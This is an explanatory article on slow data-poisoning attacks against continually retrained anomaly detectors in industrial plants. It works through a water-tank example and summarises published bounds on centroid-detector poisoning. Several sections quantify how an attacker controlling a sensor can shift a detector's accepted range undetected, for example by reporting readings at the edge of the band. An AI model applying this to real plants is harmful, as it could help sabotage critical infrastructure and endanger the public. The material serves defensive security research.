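# Slow Poisoning of Continually Updated Models in Industrial Control Systems

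## What does it mean for a model in an industrial plant to keep learning?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, actuators and supervisory computers that runs a physical process such as water treatment or chemical production. Many plants add machine-learning models to these systems, often to detect faults and attacks. Equipment wears and operating conditions change, so engineers retrain the models on fresh data from the plant. An adversary who can falsify some of that data can influence what the models learn. In slow poisoning, the adversary spreads small false changes over many updates, each building on the last, until a model no longer flags something harmful that it once would have.

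### The tank and its control loop

A water tank can illustrate a basic control loop. A sensor measures the water level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a specialised computer that works in real time, compares the measurement with a target of 500 mm and switches the inflow pump on or off. The pump is the actuator, the device that acts on the process. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop in general terms. The controller receives a measurement from the sensor, uses an algorithm and a target value to work out a command, and sends it to the actuator, which carries it out. Such loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

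Further from the water, a supervisory computer programs and oversees the controller, a screen shows operators the current state of the tank, and a database called the historian stores the readings that the controller passes on. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, note that the attack detector is typically on this supervisory side too. Its only information about the tank therefore comes from reported readings. If the sensor reports 500 mm when the water is at 700 mm, the historian stores 500 mm, and a model trained on the historian's data learns from that false reading.

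### How a detector judges a reading

An anomaly detector is a model of normal plant behaviour that raises an alert when observations depart too far from it. *Lifelong Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Faber, Corizzo and colleagues, 2023) explains that modelling normal behaviour is more practical than modelling attacks because normal data are plentiful, anomalies are scarce, and a model of normal behaviour can also catch previously unseen kinds of anomaly.

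For the tank, the simplest detector holds a single number, the expected level $\hat{y}$, which it learns as the average of past readings. Say that this is 500 mm. When the sensor reports a level $y_t$ at time $t$, the detector computes the residual, the difference between the report and the prediction, and compares its size with the detection threshold $\tau$, here 20 mm:

$$r_t = y_t - \hat{y}, \qquad \text{alert if } |r_t| > \tau.$$

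Readings from 480 to 520 mm count as normal. A reading of 512 mm leaves a residual of 12 mm and passes, while one of 530 mm leaves a residual of 30 mm and raises an alert.

Real detectors follow many signals at once and take their recent history into account. Kravchik and colleagues use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of readings through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The network is trained to rebuild normal data with little error, and it tends to rebuild data unlike the training set poorly. This error is the residual. A forecasting model predicts the next reading, and its residual is the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), which deals with falsified signals in nuclear reactors, treats both kinds of model as valid sources of residuals.

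A model of several signals learns how they move together as well as the range of each. If the pump has run for ten minutes with the outlet shut, a level that stays at 500 mm should look suspicious, even though 500 mm is the most ordinary reading. The one-number detector can't check one signal against another. This makes it easier to deceive than a good detector in a plant, and conclusions drawn from it should allow for that.

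Detectors usually add a step between residual and alarm. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) describes this process in ICS detectors as a scoring rule that turns the history of residuals into one score and an alarm rule that compares the score with a threshold, which may be fixed or change with past data. The detector of Kravchik and colleagues takes the largest residual of any signal at each moment and raises an alarm only if that value stays above the threshold throughout a short window. A splash that sends one reading to 540 mm therefore causes no alarm, but an unbroken run of such readings does if it fills the window. The window length is a compromise between false alarms and missed attacks.

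The residual measures the difference between the reported reading and the model's prediction; the detector never compares the reading with the water itself. A false reading that closely matches the prediction therefore raises no alarm, as *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* also points out. An adversary can suppress an alert by changing either the reading or the model, but if the model never updates, the adversary can only change the reading.

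### One update cycle

Plants update their models because a detector that is never updated loses accuracy as the plant around it changes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists this loss among the risks of AI in industrial plants. It advises owners to keep refining their models with new plant data to reduce both false alarms and missed events.

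Suppose the engineers update the tank's detector once a week. They collect the week's readings from the historian and apply an acceptance rule to select which ones to use for training. A common rule admits every reading that raised no alert, which here means everything from 480 to 520 mm. The engineers retrain the model on the accepted readings, perhaps with some older ones. Then they replace the old model with the new one, preferably after testing it; CISA and its partners recommend validating it in a simulated environment first.

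Suppose the sensor reads slightly high after a technician services it. The new average is 503 mm, so with the same threshold the detector accepts 483 to 523 mm. A reading of 522 mm, which last week's model would have flagged, now passes and may enter next week's training data. This update has changed which readings the next one can learn from, and such changes can add up.

The acceptance rule exists because nobody labels the data. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) notes that obtaining true labels in time is often impractical on a live data stream. It mentions two partial remedies, starting from a small labelled portion or asking a human expert about selected examples. A plant that does neither is in effect labelling data "normal" whenever the detector raises no alarm.

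Letting the current model select the data used to train its successor keeps out abrupt changes, including many accidents and crude attacks, but it is also circular. Kravchik and colleagues assume this rule and observe that it admits only gradual changes. They reasonably count it as an obstacle for the attacker, whose false training data must also go undetected. However, the rule admits any sufficiently gradual change, regardless of where it leads.

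Similar rules also occur outside industrial plants. *METANOIA* (2025) describes a general intrusion detector that looks for items that seem anomalous but have suspicion scores below a set threshold. The detector adds these items to a rehearsal pool and updates its model only when it finds some. The design makes sense because a model has most to learn from what is unfamiliar and probably harmless. But some of these items could be harmful, since a patient adversary would aim for the same range of scores.

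### Retraining, incremental updating and lifelong learning

Engineers can update a model in several ways, which differ mainly in how they treat older data. In periodic retraining from scratch, they discard the old parameters and fit a new model to data from a chosen period, such as the last three months of tank readings. Data from outside that period can affect the new model only through earlier models' decisions about which readings to accept.

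Incremental updating adjusts the existing model. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) defines it as continuous adaptation without complete retraining. The system may adjust the model after every reading or after a batch of readings. Some systems adapt all the time, while others wait until a statistical test or a threshold indicates concept drift, which is a change over time in the data or in the relation between variables that the model was trained to capture. Hybrid systems do both. In each case, the parameters retain traces of everything the model has learned, including from data that the plant may no longer store.

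Those traces fade, sometimes badly. Suppose the plant keeps the tank at 500 mm for most of the year and at 650 mm in summer, when demand is high. An engineer approves the first change by hand because the acceptance rule would reject such a large jump. The detector adjusts to levels near 650 mm over the summer, then raises alerts in autumn when the tank returns to 500 mm. This loss of earlier knowledge when a model learns new data is called catastrophic forgetting.

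*CITADEL* (Li, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) shows this forgetting in three standard anomaly detection methods (local outlier factor, isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine), which all became significantly worse on earlier tasks as new tasks arrived. The data came from intrusion detection on networks of connected devices, so the result shows that common detectors forget, but not how much a detector monitoring tank levels or flow rates would forget.

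Forgetting can be useful. Faber and colleagues give the example of a system that watches a crowd, where only the people now in view matter and old data get in the way. They argue that plants are different because a water treatment works or a power grid has several operating conditions. Some of these recur, and a detector that has forgotten one must learn it again each time it returns.

Lifelong learning, or continual learning, tries to learn from the changing stream while keeping what the model learned earlier. Faber and colleagues sort its methods into three families:

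- Replay methods store samples of earlier data, or generate artificial ones, and mix them into each update.
- Regularisation methods restrain changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier conditions.
- Dynamic architectures change the network itself, for example by adding neurons or layers when a new condition appears.

A replay detector for the tank would store readings from both seasons. If its model can represent two separate normal levels, the detector would accept values near 500 mm and near 650 mm all year. Training on the stored readings makes the model slower to change, which helps if they date from before any attack. But false readings that passed the acceptance rule may also be stored, and the detector would then keep training on them too.

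### Other models that update

Detectors are one of several kinds of model used in a plant. The guidance from CISA and its partners maps AI uses onto the plant's layers: small pre-trained models that run on the controllers, models at the supervisory level that monitor for early signs of equipment trouble, and models at site level that predict maintenance needs from the historian's records. The agencies place large language models mostly in the business network above these layers.

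Forecasters, virtual sensors and learning controllers may also learn from plant data after deployment. Forecasters predict a future value. Kravchik and colleagues cite a related case, a predictor of mass flow in an industrial boiler, which needs retraining because the feeding process is not standardised. Virtual sensors estimate a quantity that no instrument measures directly. For example, a virtual sensor might estimate a product's concentration from temperatures and flows. Learning controllers adjust their own control rule from experience.

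The consequences of a bad update depend on the model's role. When a corrupted detector fails to raise an alert, something else must still go wrong before harm occurs, but a corrupted learning controller sends its errors directly to equipment such as a pump. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates control logic, they advise safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a human must intervene.

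### What the attacker can do

The standard vocabulary comes from NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Evasion means crafting inputs that deceive a trained model without changing it. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves as the adversary wants. A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and its training procedure. For the tank, poisoning moves the 480–520 mm band, which an attacker using evasion has to accept as it is.

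Poisoning prepares the detector to accept a target attack, which is a harmful manipulation carried out later. In the example that Kravchik and colleagues use, the sensor reports a very low water level while the tank is full, so the controller keeps adding water and the tank overflows. An unpoisoned detector would flag the low reading at once. The poisoning must therefore change what the detector accepts without raising alerts in the process. It must also avoid making the detector flag ordinary readings, since a burst of false alarms would attract attention.

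Kravchik and colleagues' threat model has become the usual starting point for this problem. The attacker controls one or a few sensors, knows the past readings, and can report any value. The attacker cannot enter the protected network between the controller and the supervisory computers, so the controller and the detector receive the same false number. Kravchik and colleagues consider this more realistic than earlier evasion studies in which the attacker also controlled an internal network. Sensors may be scattered over a large area while the controller sits in a guarded building, and an attacker can swap a sensor, reprogram it, influence it from outside, or tamper with its connection.

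One objection to relying on a second level sensor is that redundant sensors protect against faults but not against deliberate attack, since the duplicates commonly share a location, a level of protection and a supplier. This is convincing for two identical sensors on the same tank, but less so for a flow meter further up the pipe, because an attacker would also have to make its readings agree with the false level.

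They also assume a white-box attacker, one who knows even how often the plant retrains, reasoning that states sponsor many attacks on such systems. NIST calls white-box assumptions very strong and says researchers use them mainly to test a system against the worst case. Success under these assumptions is therefore little evidence of how an attacker with ordinary knowledge would fare.

The single point of entry also constrains the attacker physically, because every false reading meant for the detector's training data reaches the controller too. If the sensor reports 10 mm less than the true level, the controller may add water the tank does not need, and the real level rises. Poisoning the model this way therefore risks disturbing the process, and the disturbance may show up on instruments the attacker does not control.

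## Why is drift usually treated as benign?

An attacker can poison a detector slowly only if the plant's engineers mistake the false readings for ordinary change. They usually have good reason to assume that change is ordinary. Industrial processes change all the time, models that don't account for the change stop working, and the standard tools for detecting it don't identify its cause.

### What counts as drift

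Concept drift has a short formal definition. Let $X$ stand for what a model receives and $Y$ for what it should output. Drift has occurred between times $s$ and $t$ if the joint distribution of the two has changed:

$$P_s(X,Y) \neq P_t(X,Y), \qquad \text{where } P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X).$$

Either factor can change. For example, a forecaster might predict the tank's level a minute ahead from the current level, the outflow and the state of the pump. In summer the outflow is higher and the pump runs more often, so $P(X)$ changes, but the same inputs still lead to the same level a minute later. If the pump wears, it delivers less water, and $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. Sobolewski and Wozniak (2013), in *Concept Drift Detection*, call a change in the input data virtual drift and a change in how outputs relate to inputs real drift. Real drift makes the old forecasts wrong, while virtual drift may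 do little damage unless it brings inputs that were rare in the training data.

For an anomaly detector, $Y$ is the correct label, normal or anomalous. Suppose the engineers raise the tank's target from 500 to 530 mm. The readings change, and the correct label for a reading of 530 mm changes from anomalous to normal. The historian records the new readings but no labels, so engineers who retrain on them are guessing that the correct labels have changed too. An adversary wants the engineers to make this guess when the correct labels have not changed.

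Drift also varies in speed. Sobolewski and Wozniak distinguish gradual from sudden drift. Deposits on a sensor or wear in a pump usually change the data gradually, while a new raw material or a recalibrated instrument can change it in one step. A third type, recurring drift, brings back earlier conditions, as with the tank's higher level each summer.

One piece of equipment can show several of these at once. Eindhoven University of Technology's page for a research project on power-plant boilers describes operators burning a wider range of fuels, including biofuels that are less uniform and more reactive than coal. Swings in electricity demand force frequent load changes. Even in steady operation, uneven feeding and incomplete mixing of the fuel alter the burning rate and oxygen level.

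All of these are natural drift, which comes from the process and its surroundings. The formal definition depends only on the distributions, so it also covers hostile drift, which comes from an adversary.

### What happens to a model that stays frozen

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant that researchers in Singapore use for security experiments, allows an unusually direct test of how drift affects a detector. The iTrust research group recorded data there, including staged attacks, and did so again several years later, in July 2019. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on the older recording and ran it on the newer one. The detector used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network to forecast the next readings from earlier ones, and raised an alert when the accumulated forecast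 errors passed a threshold.

The sensors' ranges had changed so much that the detector would have flagged everything on the old scale. Zizzo and colleagues therefore rescaled the new data using the means and standard deviations of its first two hours, which contained no attacks, but the detector still flagged almost everything.

They then retrained it on those two hours, or 7,200 data points, and tuned the thresholds for the best F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack data that the detector catches. The retrained detector scored 0.63, or 0.52 when they set the thresholds without attack data, as a plant would normally have to. A nearly identical detector had scored 0.83 on the older recording.

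The gap between 0.83 and 0.63 probably overstates how much performance retraining failed to recover. One easily detected attack in the older recording lasted almost ten hours and made up over 63% of the attack data, which inflates that recording's scores. The newer recording was small, with six attacks whose start and end times Zizzo and colleagues had to correct by hand. The frozen model was useless even allowing for these problems. But two recordings several years apart can't show how quickly it became useless, or whether the plant changed gradually or in a few large steps.

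Zizzo and colleagues also tested a simpler detector, a support vector machine. On the older recording, it scored 0.28 when they scaled the test data by the training data's mean and standard deviation, and 0.81 when they used the test data's own. The test data contain attacks, which also shift the mean, so natural drift may explain only part of the improvement. Still, updating only each sensor's mean and standard deviation turned a poor detector into a fairly good one. That small update can be poisoned like any other. In the LSTM test, Zizzo and colleagues knew that their two hours of fresh data were free of attacks, which a plant operator generally doesn't know.

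Forecasting models also need to adapt. A circulating fluidised bed (CFB) boiler burns fuel among hot particles kept in motion by a stream of air, and its control system needs a timely estimate of how much fuel is flowing in. If the controls don't compensate for fluctuations in the fuel, the control loops can amplify them, which lowers efficiency and shortens the life of components.

In *Online Mass Flow Prediction in CFB Boilers with Explicit Detection of Sudden Concept Drift*, Pechenizkiy, Bakker and colleagues (2010) combined a mass flow predictor with a test for abrupt change and a way of handling noise. Moving parts in the machinery disturb the sensor signal, so it can jump when the flow has not changed. The researchers tested several change detectors on recordings from a laboratory-scale boiler, using expert knowledge to construct the "true" flow for comparison, and showed that change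 detection affects prediction accuracy. The study supports handling drift explicitly, although a laboratory boiler is weak evidence of how much a full-size plant would gain.

### What a drift detector reports

Many systems use a statistical test to decide when a model needs updating. A standard one is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced so that users would not have to guess in advance how fast their data change. It keeps a window of recent values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and repeats these steps:

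1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older part and a newer part, at every possible point, and compute the average of each part.
3. Compare the difference between the two averages with a limit $\varepsilon$.
4. If the difference exceeds the limit at any split, report a change and drop the oldest values until no split exceeds it. Otherwise let the window grow.

For a window of $n$ values split into parts of $n_0$ and $n_1$, the limit is

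$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}.$$

The user chooses $\delta$, which bounds the probability of a false report at each step when the average has not changed. The limit shrinks as the two parts get longer, so a small difference counts as a change only when both parts contain many readings. The guarantee assumes independent values, but successive tank levels are not independent, so an engineer would have to space the readings out or treat the guarantee as approximate.

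Suppose the window holds 1,000 tank readings, all between 480 and 520 mm, and $\delta$ is 0.05. For a split in the middle, $m$ is 250 and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.15, or 6 mm on this 40 mm scale. If the readings average 500 mm in the older half and 507 mm in the newer half, ADWIN reports a change that the anomaly detector misses, because every reading is within the detector's threshold.

ADWIN detects the change but does not identify its cause. The average may have risen because the inflow valve now closes slowly and lets in a little extra water after each command, because an operator raised the target by 7 mm, or because an adversary replaced the readings with false ones. If the recorded numbers are the same in each case, neither ADWIN nor any other test that uses only those numbers can tell the causes apart. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as a maintenance log or an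 independent instrument, or an assumption about how attackers behave.

Some drift detectors track a model's errors instead of the raw data. This helps when the correct answers arrive soon after the predictions. A forecaster's prediction, for example, can be compared with the next reading, but if that reading is false, the measured error is unreliable. An anomaly detector's errors can't be measured this way because the labels that would provide the correct answers are missing.

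Retraining is then the default response. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) describes an industrial intrusion detector that engineers periodically retrain on data a drift detector has picked out as deviating from the training distribution. This design seeks out unusual data, which is almost the reverse of accepting only readings that raised no alert. Neither design requires anyone to establish why the data changed. *Learn to Adapt* also observes that earlier work on drift assumed no adversary, and proposes a detector meant to withstand one.

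### The reasons for presuming a natural cause

Natural changes are far more common than attacks. Suppose a hypothetical plant's drift detector reports fifty natural changes a year and one hostile change every ten years. About one report in 500 would be hostile, so an engineer who always assumed a natural cause would be right 99.8% of the time.

Treating every report as a possible attack would mean inspecting the instrument, comparing it with others and perhaps delaying the update, fifty times a year and almost always for nothing. Keeping the old model in the meantime also causes problems. In the extreme case, the frozen detector at SWaT, the alarm never stops, so operators can't tell when an attack is real and will probably learn to ignore the alarm.

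Labels would show whether drift is benign or malicious, but they are slow and expensive to obtain. *Malicious Attack Defense in Human-to-Machine Applications Through Concept Drift Adaptation* (Yu, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) lists deep inspection, forensic work and expert knowledge among the ways to label network traffic. Sensor readings are arguably even harder to label, because a false reading of 507 mm looks exactly like a true one.

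The purpose of updating is another reason to treat drift as benign. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, consider it reasonable to retrain only on data that raised no alert, because concept drift is gradual and retraining is meant to let the detector adjust to it. On this view, the model should learn a slow change that raises no alert.

### From "gradual" to "harmless"

Drift is not always gradual. The boiler predictor had to handle abrupt changes, and a new raw material may alter a process within an hour. The acceptance rule will therefore reject some harmless data, and it will also admit hostile data that changes slowly.

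A gradual change can still be evidence of a natural cause, depending on how attackers behave. Suppose that 80% of natural changes are gradual but only 10% of hostile ones are, because most attackers are crude or in a hurry. Seeing a gradual change then multiplies the odds of a natural cause by eight. If attackers instead know the acceptance rule and always move slowly, a gradual change multiplies those odds by 0.8, which makes a natural cause slightly less likely than before. The engineer would still be right to think that most gradual changes are natural, but only because attacks are rare.

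Even if attacks are rare, whether to investigate depends on how much damage a missed one would do. If one report in 500 is hostile, and an investigation would reliably expose it, then investigating every report is worthwhile whenever the loss from a missed attack is more than about 500 times the cost of one investigation. The loss from a release of toxic chemicals could easily be that large, but the loss from a blocked filter probably isn't. The presumption that drift is benign is therefore more defensible for some sensors than for others, and a plant that applies it uniformly ignores that difference.

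Natural change can be harmful too. A slow leak or a failing bearing develops gradually without an adversary, and many detectors are built to find such faults. A detector that retrains on a leak's early signs may come to treat them as normal. The control loop can also hide a fault. When deposits make the level sensor read 7 mm high, the controller tends to bring the reported level back to 500 mm, so the historian's record looks normal while the water is near 493 mm.

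Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, describe an adversary who changes a sensor's value gradually over hours. Every reading stays within the normal range, and a simple detector that ignores the order of the readings raises no alarm. This is evasion because the model stays the same, but the same manipulation becomes poisoning if the plant retrains on those readings.

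### Updating as a defence

None of this makes it safer to freeze the model. Attackers change their methods, and a model trained on last year's attacks may miss this year's. Wear and reconfiguration can also leave a frozen model out of date. Malikussaid and Sutiyo warn that when a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a plant, stops matching the equipment, an adversary can carry out an attack that the outdated model no longer flags as abnormal.

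Yu and colleagues build a defence on this reasoning. They consider systems in which a person operates a distant machine and feels its movements through haptic feedback, as in industrial automation or remote surgery. An attacker who gets into the network between operator and machine can inject false commands or alter real ones. The group's earlier defence used a classifier that stayed fixed after training and could not adapt to attacks unlike those it had learned.

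Their new system uses an adaptive random forest, a collection of decision trees that learns incrementally and updates when its error rate indicates drift. To supply the missing labels, a second model predicts the feedback that each command should produce. The system relabels each command by comparing this prediction with the machine's actual feedback, then trains the forest on the relabelled commands. Yu and colleagues report that, in a simulation of a 10 km optical network with 16 access points, the system kept the attack success rate below 3% and classified traffic in under a millisecond.

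The result is promising for network traffic, but it comes from a simulation by the system's designers, and the attacks they list aim to fool the classifier or misuse the machine, not to corrupt the relabelling. Updating is protective in this design because the labels come from the machine's physical response, whereas a plant that retrains on unflagged readings labels them normal because its own detector raised no alarm. An attacker who could also falsify the physical feedback would remove much of that advantage.

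Malikussaid and Sutiyo keep the learning further from the plant's data. In a sandbox built around a digital twin, one program searches for attacks that disrupt the process undetected, and a detector trains against those attacks. They tested the method on SWaT and on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, and attribute a significant improvement in detecting new attacks to this training.

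An adversary in the plant has fewer ways to influence the training of a detector that learns from simulated attacks. But the digital twin must be continually recalibrated using sensor readings from the real equipment. Malikussaid and Sutiyo propose cryptographic signatures to protect those readings in transit, and acknowledge that a compromised sensor can still sign false data. They suggest building security hardware into the sensors, which would make a sensor harder to impersonate but would not stop someone from heating, blocking or miscalibrating a genuine one.

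## How can changes too small to raise an alarm add up?

How far a falsified sensor can shift a detector depends mainly on how the detector updates. For the one-number tank detector, simple arithmetic is enough to calculate the shift.

### A centre that follows its data

Let $c_k$ be the expected level after $k$ updates, starting from 500 mm. To keep the calculation short, suppose the detector updates after every accepted reading instead of once a week. It accepts a reading $x_k$ within $\tau = 20$ mm of the current centre, then moves the centre a fixed fraction $w$ of the way towards it:

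$$c_{k+1} = c_k + w\,(x_k - c_k) \qquad \text{if } |x_k - c_k| \le \tau.$$

Let the update weight $w$ be 0.01. A genuine reading of 503 mm then moves the centre by 0.03 mm. An adversary who controls the sensor can raise the centre fastest by reporting the highest value the detector will accept, which is 20 mm above the centre. Each such reading moves the centre 0.2 mm, so after 300 of them the centre is at 560 mm. The detector then accepts anything from 540 to 580 mm, although a report of 580 mm would have left a residual of 80 mm at the start, and it raises an alert at 500 mm, the tank's proper level.

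No residual ever exceeded 20 mm. The detector compares each reading with the current centre and keeps no record of where the centre began, so the total movement of 60 mm never shows up in a residual. An attacker who kept readings 10 mm from the centre would need 600 steps instead of 300 to move it as far. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who moves the centre down to make a full tank look empty. All the tank figures are for an imaginary detector and don't indicate how long an attack on a real plant would take.

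Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study the same detector with any number of signals. Its centre is the average of the training points, it accepts points within a fixed radius of that centre, and it learns only from accepted points. Kloft and Laskov measure an attack's progress by the relative displacement $D$, the distance the centre has moved towards the target divided by the radius. For the tank, a shift of 60 mm gives $D = 3$.

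They prove that the adversary gains most in each step by placing a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. If the detector's memory has a fixed size of $n$ points, and each update removes the equivalent of one average point, then $i$ false points produce a displacement of

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

A memory of 100 points corresponds to an update weight of 0.01, so the theorem gives the same 300 readings for the tank. It assumes that the adversary supplies every training point and knows the model exactly, that the initial model comes from clean data, and that the radius is fixed. Kloft and Laskov think a fixed radius is reasonable because operators usually set the threshold by hand after inspecting alarms. They add that the adversary could also poison a threshold learned from the data.

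### Why forgetting makes the model cheaper to move

Now suppose the detector never forgets. Its centre is the average of every reading it has accepted, starting with 100 honest ones. The first false reading at the edge counts for 1/101 of the new average, the next for 1/102, and so on, so each moves the centre less than the one before. After $i$ false readings the total shift is

$$20\left(\frac{1}{101}+\frac{1}{102}+\dots+\frac{1}{100+i}\right) \approx 20\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{100}\right) \text{ mm}.$$

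A shift of 60 mm now takes about 1,900 readings, and the cost rises steeply with distance:

| Shift of the centre | False readings, fixed memory | False readings, growing memory |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 100 | about 170 |
| 40 mm | 200 | about 640 |
| 60 mm | 300 | about 1,900 |
| 80 mm | 400 | about 5,400 |
| 100 mm | 500 | about 14,800 |

Nelson and Joseph's *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (2006) first analysed this growing-memory case. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the bound for a detector that starts with $N$ honest points. An adversary who wants a displacement of $D$ needs at least

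$$M \ge N\,(e^{D}-1)$$

false points. For the tank this is 1,909 readings, slightly below the 1,919 that the exact sum requires. Kloft and Laskov prove the same bound in a different way.

When the centre has moved 60 mm, the original honest data carry about 5% of the weight whether the detector's memory is growing or fixed, because a displacement of $D$ always means diluting them to a share of roughly $e^{-D}$. The two kinds of memory differ in how many false readings this dilution takes. With a growing memory, the adversary can dilute the honest readings only by adding false ones, and must outnumber them about 19 to 1. With a fixed memory, the detector does much of the diluting itself, because each update cuts the weight of earlier data by 1%.

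A detector that keeps every reading is safer, but it adapts too slowly to serve the purpose of updating. Suppose the plant permanently raises the tank's level by 15 mm. After 300 genuine readings at the new level, the fixed-memory detector has moved about 14 mm, while a growing-memory detector that already held 10,000 readings has moved less than half a millimetre. For this reason, Kloft and Laskov regard the exponential bound as optimistic but not very useful.

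One suggested compromise is a large fixed memory. With 1,000 points instead of 100, the 60 mm shift takes 3,000 false readings, but the detector also takes ten times as many readings to follow a legitimate change. Changing the memory size slows or speeds up both kinds of drift together.

A detector can make room for each new point by replacing the most similar stored point, which should keep the memory diverse and preserve some older legitimate data. Kloft and Laskov simulated 500 attack steps against this rule, starting from 100 random points. With two signals, the attack progressed about as slowly as against a growing memory. With 100 signals, it progressed faster than against the simple fixed memory. Progress was linear in every case. The rule might therefore protect a detector that follows one or two signals but fail on one that follows a hundred, at least if the signals vary independently.

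### Updating in batches

A plant that retrains weekly gives the adversary fewer chances to move the edge. All of the week's false readings must fall within the band that the current model accepts, so one update can't move the tank's average by more than 20 mm, even if every reading that week is false. A 60 mm shift therefore takes at least three updates.

Barreno and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound. With $M$ false points spread over $T$ rounds of retraining, and no honest data to start with,

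$$D \le T-(T-1)\,M^{-1/(T-1)} \le T.$$

For a displacement of 3, the bound requires at least 27 points over four rounds and about 10 over ten rounds. These numbers are tiny because no honest data hold the centre back, so only the comparison between them is informative. Frequent updates reduce the number of false points needed because the adversary can place each new point beyond the previous edge. Points added early also stay in the average and make it harder to move later.

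### What honest readings do to the shift

So far every reading has been false. If some are honest, they pull the centre back towards 500 mm, and they pull harder the further it has moved. Suppose a fraction $v$ of the readings is false. On average, a false reading pushes the centre up in proportion to 20 mm, and an honest one pulls it down in proportion to the current shift $d$. The two forces balance when

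$$v \cdot 20 = (1-v)\cdot d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = 20\,\frac{v}{1-v} \text{ mm}.$$

If 5% of the readings are false, the centre settles about 1 mm above 500 mm. At 20% it settles 5 mm above, and at 50% it settles 20 mm above. To move it 60 mm, the adversary would have to falsify 75% of the readings. Once the centre has settled, continuing at the same rate doesn't move it further, because the new readings only maintain the balance.

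Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, prove this for a fixed memory of $n$ points. The expected displacement after $i$ readings, honest and false together, is

$$E(D_i) = \left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-v}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{v}{1-v},$$

which rises towards $v/(1-v)$ and never passes it. The variation around this average shrinks as the memory grows. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

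- Each reading is false with the same probability $v$, independently of the others.
- The honest readings come from one unchanging distribution, centred on the detector's original centre and lying within its radius.
- The detector accepts every honest reading, however far its centre has moved.

The last assumption is the weakest, and it breaks down on the tank well before the centre has moved 20 mm. Suppose the honest readings are spread evenly from 490 to 510 mm. Once the centre passes 510 mm, the detector starts rejecting the lowest of them, which pull hardest. From then on, the total pull weakens as the centre rises. The honest readings therefore pull hardest when the shift is 10 mm, and they can hold the centre there only if

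$$v \cdot 20 \le (1-v)\cdot 10,$$

which means that at most a third of the readings are false. Above a third there is no balance, and the centre keeps moving until the detector rejects every honest reading and the adversary meets no resistance at all. So the simple formula's 20 mm limit at a false share of 50% is wrong for this detector, which has no limit at that share.

These figures depend heavily on how widely the genuine readings are spread. If they fill the band from 480 to 520 mm evenly, the critical share of false readings falls from a third to a fifth, and a 5% share moves the centre about 2 mm instead of 1 mm.

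The runaway would be noisy, though. In the narrower case, the detector rejects half of the honest readings by the time its centre reaches 520 mm. Kloft and Laskov turn this into a safeguard in their 2012 paper. If the detector rejects more than a fraction $\alpha$ of honest points, the system restores the original centre. With this rule, and if the honest data are symmetric about the original centre along the direction of attack, the expected displacement stays below

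$$\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

If 5% of readings are false and false alarms are capped at 0.5%, the bound is about 1.2 mm on the tank's scale. In the runaway example, the same cap would stop the centre at about 10 mm. But operators would have to know which alerts were false, and a plant without labels can only estimate that. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, perhaps for a day, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate.

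### How well experiments match the theorems

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on web traffic. They recorded ten days of requests to a research institute's server, described each request by the three-byte sequences in it, and used 20 real exploits as targets. When the adversary controlled all new data, replacing between 2% and 35% of the 250 training points was enough to make the detector accept an exploit. The attack progressed linearly, as predicted, but at about half the rate given by the formula for a simple fixed memory. They attribute the slower rate to the approximations needed to turn an ideal attack point into a valid web request.

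The partial-control formula, which gives the smallest share of traffic that an adversary must control for each exploit, closely predicted the results of simulated attacks. The predicted shares ranged from 5.5% for the nearest exploit to 15.2% for the most distant. In simulation, an attack using the nearest exploit failed when the adversary controlled 4.5% of traffic and succeeded at 6%, while one using the most distant failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

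These results check the formula well, but only over short distances. The most distant exploit required a displacement of just 0.18, which would be 3.6 mm on the tank. Kloft and Laskov point out that a growing memory and a fixed one behave almost alike over such distances, so the web data can't confirm that attacking a growing memory takes exponentially more points. The data also don't test the runaway, which needs a shift large enough for the detector to reject many honest points. The case for a large difference between the two kinds of memory rests on the proofs, which are sound for this detector.

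### A sensor whose every reading is false

The partial-control limit applies to a web server, where an adversary's requests arrive among everyone else's. An adversary who has taken over a level sensor, as in the threat model of Kravchik and colleagues, can replace every reading it sends. Then $v$ is 1, no genuine readings pull the centre back, and the displacement is again $i/n$, which has no limit. The cap on false alarms doesn't limit it either, because the detector receives no genuine readings from that sensor to reject.

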